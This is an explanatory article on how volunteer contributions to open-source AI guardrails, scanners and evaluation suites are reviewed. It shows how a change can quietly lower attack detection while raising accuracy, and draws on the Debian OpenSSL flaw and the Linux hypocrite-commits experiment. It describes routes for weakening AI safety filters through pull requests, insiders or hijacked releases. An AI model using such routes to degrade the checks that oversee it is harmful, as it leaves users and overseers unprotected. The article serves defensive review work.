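# Open contributions to AI safety tools and the risk of weakened protection

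## How open-source AI safety tools are built and changed

Open-source AI safety tools are programs that filter, scan or test AI systems to prevent or find harmful behaviour. Anyone may read and copy their source code and propose changes to it. Companies place some of these tools between a chatbot and its users. Security teams run others against a model before launch, and researchers use them to measure what a model can do. The firms and institutes that maintain the tools usually accept corrections and additions from volunteers, many of whom they have never met. Volunteers can submit a change that weakens a filter in the same way as any other change, and whether anyone notices the weakening depends on how the change is checked and who checks it.

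### Guardrails, scanners and evaluation suites

A guardrail is a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. NeMo Guardrails, a Python library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a typical example. A developer puts it between an application and a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to "block, alter, or validate" what passes in either direction, as NVIDIA's *Overview* puts it. NVIDIA calls the individual checks rails. An input rail examines the user's message before it reaches the model and can reject it or rewrite it, for instance by masking a phone number. An output rail does the same to the reply. Other rails steer the dialogue, filter documents that the application retrieves, or check the tools that the model calls. A configuration with no rails forwards every request to the model, so all the protection comes from the rails themselves.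 Some are NVIDIA's own, and others come from community models and outside companies.

Guardrails AI uses smaller components called validators, each of which tests a text for one thing, such as a sensitive topic. It is less clear who maintains the framework now. Harvey (2026), a company that makes AI agents for legal work, announced on 9 September that it had bought the start-up behind the framework, which developers were downloading more than 250,000 times a month. The team was to start work immediately on Harvey's own AI projects, and Harvey announced no plan for the open-source framework. *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (beam, 2026), a page on an automated tracking site, dated the last change to 26 August and counted 79 contributors. An automated tracker is weak evidence, but the date is consistent with the team having moved to other work.

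A scanner searches models, code or prompts for known dangers or weaknesses. Someone runs it, reads the results and decides what to fix. NVIDIA's scanner is garak. Leon Derczynski, a research scientist at the company, leads it together with the NeMo Guardrails team, according to his NVIDIA profile page. garak sends a model many simulated attacks, called probes, then uses detectors to judge from the answers whether any attack worked. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their faults. According to Microsoft, in the simplest case PyRIT takes a prompt, converts it into another form, sends it to the target system and scores the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* reports that Microsoft and other model developers use PyRIT extensively.

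Evaluation suites are collections of ready-made tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Inspect Evals, a large suite with more than 120 evaluations, runs on a testing framework called *Inspect*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops the framework with Meridian Labs. According to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the release of 23 November, the London nonprofit Generality Labs maintains the suite, although the page's "author" field still names the institute.

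The detection rate of a guardrail or scanner is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Many of these tools score each text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A developer who raises the threshold to reduce false positives will usually lower the detection rate too. A fall in the detection rate, overall or for one kind of harm, is a loss of protection, even if no one intended it.

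### From pull request to installation

Suppose a volunteer notices that a NeMo Guardrails check for phone numbers misses the formats common in Indonesia. The project keeps its files on the code-hosting site GitHub, in a repository that records every past version. Before sending any code, the volunteer opens an issue, a public note that describes the problem. Under the project's *Contributing Guidelines*, maintainers, who have authority to accept changes and publish releases, accept no pull request without an issue. By June 2026, the project's instructions for AI coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, were stricter. They barred an agent from preparing a pull request for submission until the issue had been through triage and been assigned to a named human. Someone inside the project can therefore reject the proposed work before there is any code to review.

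The volunteer then makes a fork, which is a personal copy of the repository, edits the files there, and records the edits as commits, which are saved sets of changes with short explanations. NVIDIA requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their work, either in a written statement or by cryptographically signing the commit. The certification concerns licensing, and a signature shows that the holder of a particular key made the commit, but neither shows whether the change is good.

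When the edits are ready, the volunteer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that others review before it goes in. This starts continuous integration, a set of automated checks that the maintainers chose in advance and that report a pass or a failure. The checks cover things like formatting, and they run the project's tests, which execute pieces of the code and compare the results with what the test's author expected. At garak, code must pass every test before it goes in, and contributors must write tests for whatever they add. This is normal and mostly good practice, but it means that the outsider who wrote the change often wrote its test too. For another of its AI Red Team's projects, Microsoft also requires 80% coverage, meaning that the tests must run at least 80% of the code, though this doesn't measure how many attacks the tool catches.

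For practical reasons, such tests are limited in what they exercise. NeMo Guardrails does not allow its unit tests, which check single parts of the program, to call a live language model, and its default test run replaces the model that compares texts by meaning with a predictable stand-in. Inspect Evals runs its slow tests separately at night, according to its *Technical Contribution Guide*. Both choices make sense because tests that run on every proposed change need to be quick and give consistent results, but a pass then shows mainly that the code runs as its author expected.

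People then review the change, often after an AI tool has done so. NeMo Guardrails uses two AI review services, CodeRabbit and Greptile, and contributors must deal with every open comment before asking a maintainer to review. Inspect Evals also begins with a review by a language model. Few people review each change. NVIDIA promises a review by at least one maintainer for each pull request, and Microsoft promises one by a member of PyRIT's core team. Garak's developers write that they review "almost all" of what they receive.

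Merging writes the change into the project's own files and requires commit rights, which are permission to change those files directly. Under Microsoft's *Contributing* rules for PyRIT, only a member of the AI Red Team can merge, and that person checks that the author has added or updated tests and, where necessary, documentation. Rules of this kind do not prevent the same person from reviewing and merging a change.

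At this stage, most users are still running the old version. To reach them, maintainers (or an automated system they have set up) build a release package and upload it to PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public collection of software that programmers can install with a one-line command. The release package is separate from the public source files and may differ from them. Often it is just older. For example, garak's developers update the PyPI version periodically and direct anyone who wants a newer one to GitHub. The developer who installs the package makes the last decision, which is whether to fix an exact version and upgrade by hand or take whatever is newest. People who chat with the finished product have no say in this and usually don't know the tool is there.

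### What outsiders contribute, and why projects want it

Much of what volunteers contribute has nothing to do with catching harm. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a report to funders on Manifund, one independent developer counted 56 merged pull requests from seven months of work: 28 to Inspect, 25 to Inspect Evals and three to related projects. The new features included score editing and a way to refresh access keys, part of the routine maintenance that any software project needs.

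Detection rules affect protection more directly. Some are simple text patterns. For example, the Guardrails AI validator for leaked secrets checks text against common patterns of API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, according to its PyPI listing. Others are whole new probes or detectors for a scanner. A threshold may be a single number in a settings file. Outsiders also supply examples for training classifiers and for testing whether they have learned what to flag. NVIDIA tells contributors' AI agents not to add synthetic (machine-made) datasets "without clear provenance and maintainer alignment".

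Dependencies are outside software that a program needs to work, and a pull request can add one or move to a newer version of it. NeMo Guardrails asks contributors to submit these changes separately from unrelated ones. Its options for detecting personal data show why, since they include validators from Guardrails AI. Since version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI has distributed its validators as separate public packages on PyPI, each of which can change independently. A change to one of them can therefore alter the protection in a NeMo Guardrails application that uses it, even though no NVIDIA maintainer reviewed the change.

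Documentation is a common first contribution. It can affect protection because it includes example configurations that users copy. NVIDIA instructs coding agents not to change the software's default model parameters "as a documentation update".

Projects want outside contributions because harmful inputs change faster than one team can follow. NVIDIA's launch post, *Right on Track*, presented building good guardrails as a continuing community effort, and garak's developers describe it as a tool that discovers weaknesses and can handle changing targets. A team that reads only English and Mandarin will also struggle to write a good list of Swahili threats, or to notice that a harmless Swahili phrase keeps triggering the filter, while a Swahili speaker can do both. For evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute also cited duplicated work and a lack of peer review, because organisations had been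 building the same tests separately.

A project can also refuse all changes. The repository of LLM Guard, another open-source guardrail library, became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben on the blog of the vendor Grepture. People can still install the library, and strangers can't weaken it through pull requests, but it also can't be updated to detect new attacks.

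Accepting outside help takes a lot of supervision, as the history of Inspect Evals shows. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes volunteers working in five-week cohorts, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. The manager and a peer reviewed each volunteer's plan before coding began, and later reviewed the draft code. On 8 May 2026, the project stopped taking code for new evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that thorough quality checks on every submission created too much friction and did not scale. Authors now keep evaluations in their own repositories, and the project lists them. Each listing points to one exact commit, so an author's later edits do not reach users who follow the listing until someone updates it. Inspect Evals has an AI model check new and substantially changed listings for security problems, and a maintainer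 can overrule its objections. By late November, the project had tightened its policy again, and only contributors with prior approval may now send pull requests. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it.

The maintainers gave quality and compatibility as the reasons for the May change, not fear of sabotage. The change still matters for security because users of a listed evaluation rely much more on its outside author, while users of evaluations already in the collection rely on the project's reviewers.

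### Three routes for a harmful change

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust and install. In an open-source safety tool, the harmful change could arrive in a stranger's pull request that passes review. It could also come from a contributor who earns commit rights through useful work and then abuses them, as the attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in the XZ Utils compression library did. Or an attacker could take over an account or release system and publish a harmful package directly. This happened in 2026 to Guardrails AI (NVD, *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*) and, according to Arghire (2026) in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, to the AI library LiteLLM.

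The central question is whether review can stop a harmful pull request from a stranger, who has no standing in the project and no more access than any member of the public. Projects designed their review for this case, so if tests, automated reviewers and a maintainer together cannot stop such a change, openness itself is the weak point. Even perfect review of pull requests would leave the other two routes open. A trusted insider may be the person who approves changes, and someone with stolen credentials can upload a package to PyPI without any reviewer seeing it.

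Knowing who sent a change is of limited help. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among 12 participants from six US government agencies. The participants observed that buyers of commercial software have to trust the vendor, whereas trust in open source rests on the code and the process that delivered it. They wanted to know who had taken part in that process, but they also found it difficult to determine the intent behind a commit. A careless volunteer and a saboteur can send the same code, but a maintainer can measure how that code affects the detection rate without knowing anything about the sender.

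## Why a loss of protection can go unnoticed

A maintainer has to measure both the detection rate and the false positive rate to see how a change affects protection. Harmless requests may outnumber attacks by a thousand to one in ordinary traffic, so in any figure that combines the two rates, a small improvement in the false positive rate can outweigh a large fall in the detection rate.

### The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

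A guardrail might score each request from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles an attack, then flag those that score above a threshold. Most attacks score high and most harmless requests score low, but the two groups overlap. For example, a nurse's question about the lethal dose of paracetamol might score 70, while a real attack scores 60. No threshold would then classify both correctly. A threshold of 50 flags both, 80 lets both through, and 65 flags only the nurse's question.

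*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for the two rates that a guardrail has at a fixed threshold. The operating point can move even if the threshold stays the same, for example when developers update the language model on which the guardrail depends. The paper counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double, so that it blocks too much ("fails closed"), or fall to half or less ("fails open"). A sharp drop in false positives can mean that the tool now flags less of everything, including attacks.

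A better detector can improve both rates because it separates the two groups more cleanly, but with a given detector the trade-off can be severe. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The test included 1,472 harmless texts that are hard to tell from attacks. To catch at least half of the attacks, one detector had to wrongly flag at least 15.5% of these texts. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. A maintainer who wanted a false positive rate of 5% on such texts would have to let most attacks through or find a better detector.

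### A change that raises accuracy and misses more attacks

Suppose a guardrail handles 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them attacks. A contributor proposes a change that cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, but also the detection rate from 95% to 85%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 950 | 850 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 4,995 |
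| All errors | 10,040 | 5,145 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Share of flagged requests that are attacks (precision) | 8.7% | 14.5% |

Three times as many attacks get through, yet accuracy rises, and so does precision. The reason is in the formula for accuracy:

accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Here p is the share of requests that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. Since p is 0.001, the detection rate has a weight of one in a thousand. A guardrail that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, which is better than either version in the table.

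On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless requests, the same change would lower accuracy from 97% to about 92%. So two maintainers could both calculate accuracy correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same pull request, if one measures it on live traffic and the other on a balanced test set.

Precision also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, 8.3% if one in 1,000 is, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is. *PIDS-Bench* calculated the effect for detectors it had tested, and the precision of one fell from 89.3% to 7.0% when the share of injections dropped from one text in 10 to one in 1,000. A change in precision between two months may therefore be due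 to a change in how common attacks are, even if the tool works as well as before.

The proposed change could still be a good one. It blocks 4,995 fewer harmless requests but misses 100 more attacks, which is about 50 harmless requests spared for each additional missed attack. A team that considers a missed attack less than 50 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request should accept the change. Accepting it might be right for a filter that keeps rude words out of a recipe app, but it would be reckless for one that stops a chatbot from helping with nerve agents. A shared library may have both teams among its users, and no single setting suits both.

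Totals also don't show which cases got worse. The 100 extra misses might be spread over many kinds of attack or all be of one kind that the tool used to catch. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of small language models. The newer versions did better on average but failed some tasks that the older ones had got right. For example, one model's answer for the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey. On one set of programming tasks, the older versions solved 43 to 125, depending on the model, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. These were general-purpose models rather than guardrails, but many guardrails rely on a language model. An update to such a model can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code, as Zhou (2026)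 points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*.

### Why complaints mostly concern false alarms

Users notice at once when a guardrail blocks a harmless request, and they may complain. If it misses an attack, the attacker has no reason to report it, and the victim may never find out. Even conscientious maintainers will therefore hear many arguments for making the tool less strict and few for making it stricter.

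Security monitoring has long records of what happens under this kind of pressure. Companies run detection rules on their computers' activity logs, and each match raises an alert for an analyst to check. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites earlier research on one monitoring centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. When a rule produces too many false alarms, someone usually adds an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular circumstance. For example, one rule raised an alert whenever an antivirus program was upgrading itself, so a maintainer added an exclusion and noted the reason beside it. The fix was sensible, but the file did not record when anyone should reconsider it.

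Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such decisions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers and contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Their explanation is that people bothered by unwanted alerts have a reason to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for withdrawing one, which requires finding out why it was added and whether anything now depends on it. Exclusions lasted about as long in rules that alone covered an attack technique as in other rules, so people do not seem to have reviewed the riskier exclusions sooner.

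A second study, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), gives a less one-sided picture. It examined 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and from a collection run by the software company Splunk, and found that about a quarter to a third of the rules alternated between wider coverage and fewer false alarms. This is compatible with the first study's findings, since a rule can gain coverage in one place while its old exclusions remain in another. Neither study counted the attacks that the rules missed as a result. Together they show that maintainers do widen their rules but rarely revisit the exceptions they have already made.

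### The Debian OpenSSL flaw, 2006 to 2008

A change can also destroy protection even when nobody intended a trade-off. The best-known case involves Debian, a version of the Linux operating system maintained by volunteers, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. OpenSSL also generates keys, the secret numbers that computers use to prove their identity. A key is safe only if nobody can guess it, so OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data from the computer into a pool and draws random numbers from that pool.

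In April 2006, a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a program that looks for memory errors, was producing warnings about OpenSSL. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) recounts how the Debian developer Kurt Roeckx traced the warnings to two lines of code. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove them, and said he did not know how this would affect the random number generator. He received few replies, and none objected. One, from an OpenSSL email address, was in favour "if it helps with debugging". Roeckx removed both lines from Debian's version.

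Russ Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that the two lines looked almost identical, but only one could be removed safely, because the other mixed the unpredictable data into the pool. Without it, the only input that still varied unpredictably was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program. Process IDs then went no higher than 32,767, so an affected computer could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, and an attacker could compute all of them in advance.

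Debian released the first faulty version on 17 September 2006 and announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, according to its advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008). By then, the flaw had lasted almost 20 months and spread to Debian's stable release and to Ubuntu, a popular system based on Debian.

Throughout that time the software kept working. It produced keys in the right format, and servers used them to set up encrypted connections. Russ Cox wrote that, within a single run of a program, the generator would have passed any test of randomness he could imagine, because each stream of numbers looked random by itself. The fault showed only when someone compared the results of separate runs. As a safeguard against this kind of failure, OpenSSL kept a running estimate of how much unpredictable data it had collected and would not produce random numbers if the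 estimate was too low. After the change, the estimate still rose as data arrived, although OpenSSL no longer mixed the data into the pool. The safeguard did not check whether the numbers coming out were hard to guess.

In 2008, Russ Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found the flaw. A reader later suggested generating 100,000 keys and analysing them statistically. If each key came from a separate run, duplicates would have been certain, since only 32,767 keys were possible. The test is easy to design for anyone who knows which property to measure.

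Some people did see symptoms. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes how a system administrator noticed in 2007 that more than half of his newly installed Debian systems shared a single key. He could not reproduce the problem because the extra commands he ran while investigating changed the process IDs, so he replaced the duplicate keys and moved on. In early May 2008, GitHub found that some users could open other people's repositories. Palmer (2024), in *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability*, recalls that suspicion first fell on his own recent change to GitHub's login software. Investigators found pairs of strangers with identical keys, but they had not found the cause when Debian announced the vulnerability.

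Debian credits Luciano Bello with discovering the flaw. In a chat log that a reader posted under Russ Cox's essay, Bello said he found it by accident when he needed many prime numbers and noticed repeats. Palmer wrote in 2024 that he had still not found a description of exactly when and how Bello made the discovery. This evidence suggests that Debian learned of the flaw because one person doing an unusual task noticed an odd result and had time to investigate it.

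Repair took much longer than the software update, because keys made by the faulty version stayed weak until someone replaced them. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, found that 855 of 355,055 keys used to sign email (0.24%) were weak because of the same flaw. A faulty guardrail is easier to repair, since a corrected version protects every new request once a developer installs it. But it can't undo attacks that have already got through, and developers won't know to look for those attacks if nobody noticed the fault.

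### Effect and intent

Nothing in the record suggests that Roeckx meant harm. He was trying to fix a real nuisance, and he asked for advice in public. Mark Cox (2008), who worked for the software company Red Hat, wrote in *The Debian/Ubuntu SSL bug* that the change had gone to OpenSSL's own mailing list and no one had really noticed the bad side effect. The keys would have been exactly as weak if a saboteur had removed the same lines. A maintainer therefore cannot infer a contributor's intent from a change's effect, or assume that a well-meant change is safe. The guardrail change that let 100 more attacks through, for example, could come from an attacker, an engineer worn down by complaints, or a team that had weighed the tradeoffs and chosen well.

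Russ Cox drew a different lesson from the Debian case, which he called a failure of process. He argued that a proper code review, with the old and new versions of the file side by side, would probably have exposed the mistake. He may well be right, since the people who replied to Roeckx probably never looked at the code in context. But such a review works only if the reviewer understands the code and notices the problem. Measuring the effect of a change can reveal a loss of protection even when no reviewer has spotted it, provided someone has chosen the right thing to measure.

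The maintainers of a guardrail are better placed to notice a loss of protection than Debian was, because they already know which property matters and can run the old and new versions on the same labelled attacks and harmless requests. If they report the results for attacks and harmless requests separately, and for each kind of harm, a rise in overall accuracy cannot hide a fall in detection. They still have to decide whether any fall is acceptable.

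Maintainers must correct any change that weakens protection, and if it was sabotage, they must also withdraw the contributor's access and re-examine everything else that person sent. Trust in contributors also matters where measurement is weak, because a test set can reveal losses only among the kinds of attack it contains. Safety tools therefore need checks on both the contributor's intent and the effect of each change, and the checks on effect should apply to every contributor, including those the maintainers have trusted for years.

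## The hypocrite-commits experiment on the Linux kernel

The Debian developer who weakened OpenSSL did so by mistake. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a stranger could deliberately get a flaw past reviewers. They used false identities to send a few small patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core program of the Linux operating system. (A patch is a proposed change, which kernel developers usually send by email instead of opening a pull request.) Each patch seemed to fix a minor problem, but the researchers intended it to introduce a worse one. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* calls such a change a "hypocrite commit".

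Their paper concluded that the attack was practical, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it for 2021. The researchers withdrew it in April 2021, after a senior kernel developer banned their university from contributing and others began to recheck hundreds of its earlier changes.

### What the researchers sent and what became of it

A kernel contributor emails a patch to the few maintainers responsible for the code it changes and copies it to a public mailing list. The maintainers read it, sometimes run tools on it, and apply it if they think it is right.

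In December 2020, Wu and Lu described the experiment in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work*. They wrote that they had prepared three flawed patches, each under five lines long, and a correct version of each. Once a maintainer replied that a patch "looks good", they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply the correct one. By their account, maintainers agreed in all three cases and no flawed patch entered any version of Linux. This implies that maintainers had approved all three flawed patches, although Wu and Lu did not say so outright.

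The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, came to a different conclusion in May 2021. *Trust and the Linux kernel* (Kroah-Hartman, 2025), a set of talk slides by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who sat on the Board and maintains the kernel's stable releases, summarises its report. According to the slides, the researchers sent four patches between 9 and 21 August 2020, and maintainers turned down three of them. They rejected one instantly, recognised that the other two were incorrect, and suggested better solutions. The sender ignored one of these suggestions and apologised in reply to the other. Maintainers accepted the fourth patch, but it did no damage because the researchers had misunderstood the code and accidentally written a valid change. Kernel developers later removed it because it came from a false identity.

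Jonathan Corbet, editor of the kernel news site LWN, counted five patches in an article that destinyland quotes at length in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The fifth was an ordinary bug fix that the researchers had sent from one of the false accounts by mistake. The University of Minnesota gave its own count in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

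| Account | Patches sent | Patches with a real flaw | What maintainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lu, December 2020 | 3 | 3 | Nothing flawed |
| Corbet, quoted by destinyland, April 2021 | 5, one by mistake | 3 | Nothing flawed |
| University of Minnesota, May 2021 | 4 | 3 | Nothing |
| Kroah-Hartman, from the Board's report | 4, and one more by mistake | 3 | One valid patch, later removed |

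All four accounts report three flawed patches, but they do not all mean the same three. Kroah-Hartman notes that the paper had presented the valid patch as flawed. If so, a patch that the authors believed to be harmful entered the kernel, and their safeguard did not work as they described. The patch was harmless only because they had misjudged it.

The Board's version is better supported. It rests on publicly archived emails, and the university checked and confirmed the findings. The university nevertheless said that all four patches "were stopped before making it past the review stage", which is hard to reconcile with the acceptance of one. Kroah-Hartman is not a neutral witness, since he imposed the ban, and Corbet helped a little with the Board's report.

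It is less clear how well the reviewers did. Kroah-Hartman wrote in his slides that maintainers caught all the patches and that "our development model works", but his next line is "We got lucky". Corbet wrote that maintainers sometimes rejected the flawed patches for reasons other than the bugs that the researchers had planted. Such a rejection protects users on that occasion, but it doesn't show that the reviewer saw the danger. One reviewer also disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a flaw. In LWN's *Comments on "Looking back at the UMN episode"* (2021), the reviewer, whose username is error27, recalled that the researchers had blamed him for missing a memory error and had not accepted his answer that the error did not exist.

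### Causes, the 9.8% figure and remedies

The paper gives three general reasons why a harmful patch might get through. First, anyone may send a patch, and projects rarely verify who the sender is. Second, maintainers are mainly volunteers and have too little time for the volume they receive. According to the paper, the Linux community gets more than 400 email bug reports a day. Third, the code is too complex for any reviewer to know all of it. When Wu and Lu wrote the paper, the kernel had more than 28 million lines of code from over 22,000 contributors.

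The researchers supported this with historical data. They searched CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, for kernel vulnerabilities where they could find both the change that caused the flaw and the one that fixed it. Of these vulnerabilities, 9.8% came from minor patches, which they defined as changes of fewer than 30 lines that added no new features. This gave them 138 cases, all accidental. One such flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

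The 9.8% is the share of vulnerabilities that began in minor patches, but people can easily misread it as the share of minor patches that cause vulnerabilities. The paper does not give the latter, which a maintainer would need to judge how suspicious to be of a small fix. That share is probably far lower than 9.8%, because small patches are very common and only about one in ten of the vulnerabilities began in them. Earlier research cited in the paper found that more than 70% of bug-fixing patches change fewer than 30 lines. The 9.8% does show that a short, well-meant patch can carry a security flaw past review.

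Wu and Lu proposed several remedies:

- Projects should have contributors agree to a statement that they do not intend to introduce bugs.
- They should verify contributors' identities, or accept changes only from reputable people and organisations.
- They should use stronger automated analysis and run tests directed at the code that a patch changes.
- Maintainers should accept some patches that guard against likely future problems, which they usually refuse because nothing is broken yet.
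- More people should read each patch, including everyone who has worked on that part of the code before.

The first proposal would do little against a saboteur, who can simply lie. Kroah-Hartman points out that the researchers themselves agreed to the kernel's legal declaration for contributors while using false names. Identity checks would have made the experiment harder, but the researchers admit that verifying people online is difficult, and a verified contributor can still make mistakes or turn hostile. Better testing and more people reading the code would help against both accidents and sabotage, because neither depends on the contributor's honesty. But they need money and time, which the researchers had identified as scarce.

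Before submitting the paper, the researchers consulted kernel developers, who were unenthusiastic. The developers said they already knew patches could introduce bugs, that they would fix code only when it went wrong, and that the community was built on trust and would not assume some contributors were malicious.

### What three patches can show

Derek Jones, on his blog The Shape of Code, objected that three submissions are too few for meaningful statistics and that the paper does not state how many of them passed review. He is right, and the same objection applies to people who cite the episode as proof that kernel review works.

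If reviewers miss a share *p* of patches like these, the chance that they stop three in a row is (1 − *p*)³. If they miss half, they will still stop all three one time in eight, and if they miss 63%, about 5% of the time. Three rejections are therefore compatible with review that fails more often than it succeeds. Three approvals, if Wu and Lu had really obtained them, would likewise have been compatible with a miss rate as low as 37%. The calculation assumes that the patches were a random sample of some larger group, but Wu and Lu picked them by hand.

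The researchers also ended each test early, when a maintainer had written "looks good" but had not yet merged the patch. A merged patch goes through further testing before most people run it, and this catches some flaws. According to Kroah-Hartman, 13,587 of the kernel's 79,662 commits in 2021 were marked as fixes for earlier commits, and 26% of those fixed problems that had not yet reached a final release. The other fixes came later, so the testing misses many flaws. Wu and Lu also wrote that an attacker might not have been able to exploit the flaws they planted.

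Their experiment also involved only one project, written in C, where programmers manage memory by hand. The planted flaws were memory errors that depend on this. NeMo Guardrails is written in Python, which manages memory automatically, so such errors would rarely arise in the library's own code. The three general causes apply more widely. A guardrail is much smaller than the kernel and so easier to understand, but each change may have only one reviewer. A reviewer who knows the kernel well enough can in principle find a memory error by reading the code, but nobody can tell how many attacks a new threshold or word list will miss just by reading it.

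The paper's more informative evidence came from public records and required no deception. Besides examining the 138 accidental cases, Wu and Lu used records from January 2015 to August 2020 to compare memory errors of one type that maintainers blocked in review with others that got through. In their baseline group, maintainers blocked 56.6% of the errors. They treat this figure as an upper limit because people have not yet found every flaw that got through.

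### The ban and the review of 435 commits

The immediate cause of the ban was a new set of patches rather than the paper. Another developer at the University of Minnesota sent them on 6 April 2021, based on the results of an experimental bug-finding tool. The patches were poor, and kernel developers suspected that the deception was continuing. On 20 April, Kroah-Hartman asked the senders to stop. A researcher replied that the patches had nothing to do with the earlier study, but Kroah-Hartman called for maintainers to reject everything from the university until someone had established the facts. The next day, the university announced in its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) that it had suspended the research.

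By 22 April, the Board had stated that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Kernel developers had reasonably but incorrectly inferred bad intent because the bad code came from a university that had deceived them before. The ban also covered the wrong addresses, since the deceptive patches had come from Gmail accounts.

Kroah-Hartman had meanwhile proposed to undo 190 of the university's past changes. Undoing a correct fix brings the original bug back, so developers had to examine each one by hand. The Board widened this into a review of 435 commits, with the results that Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* lists:

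| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Kroah-Hartman's slides list about 20% of the patches as incorrect. That figure seems to include every commit outside the "correct" row, even those that no longer mattered or that predated the group. The incorrect commits and the already fixed ones together make up 64 of 435, or about 15%.

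This is much better evidence about review than the three planted patches. Maintainers had accepted all 64 through the normal process, and 39 of the mistakes, about one for every 11 commits, were still there when the Board's volunteers looked again. The patches came from one university, so the rate may not hold for other contributors, and Corbet noted that most of them dealt with obscure problems that users would rarely meet. Still, maintainers had accepted dozens of faulty changes from honest contributors who didn't intend to introduce mistakes.

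The second review took a lot of work. Kroah-Hartman credits 95 developers in his slides, while David Wheeler, commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), counted 85 names in the report. None of these accounts gives the hours worked. The corrections entered the main version of the kernel on 20 May and seven older supported versions by 3 June.

Some kernel developers thought the response had been unfair. A notice attached to the removals said that commits from the university's addresses had been sent in "bad faith". Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, asked whether the community owed the university an apology, and quoted the Board member Kees Cook's admission that the phrasing was "sub-optimal". Relations recovered slowly. Kroah-Hartman recounts that in November 2021 he and Cook refused a request to resume sending patches.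 Patches arrived the next month anyway, and developers found them incorrect. In February 2022, the university admitted that it had not yet provided the training it had promised. That April, it brought in an experienced kernel developer to help.

### The ethics of testing maintainers

Four security professionals and academics, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, made the first formal complaint long before the ban, in a letter to the conference's chairs titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They argued that the researchers had experimented on people without any sign of approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks such research at American universities. They also feared for users, because automated systems copy kernel changes into older versions, and a flawed patch might spread further than the correction meant to follow it. They warned that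 honest studies would suffer if open-source developers stopped trusting researchers.

René Mayrhofer, another signatory, later wrote in the comments on LWN's article that wasting people's time without their consent harms them even if it doesn't injure them, and that the researchers had also deceived them. In his view, researchers may go without consent only in very limited cases, where asking for it would defeat a purpose of overriding public interest, and then only under close independent oversight. Wheeler cited the *Belmont Report* of 1979, which requires informed consent and is the basis of American rules on federally funded research with human subjects.

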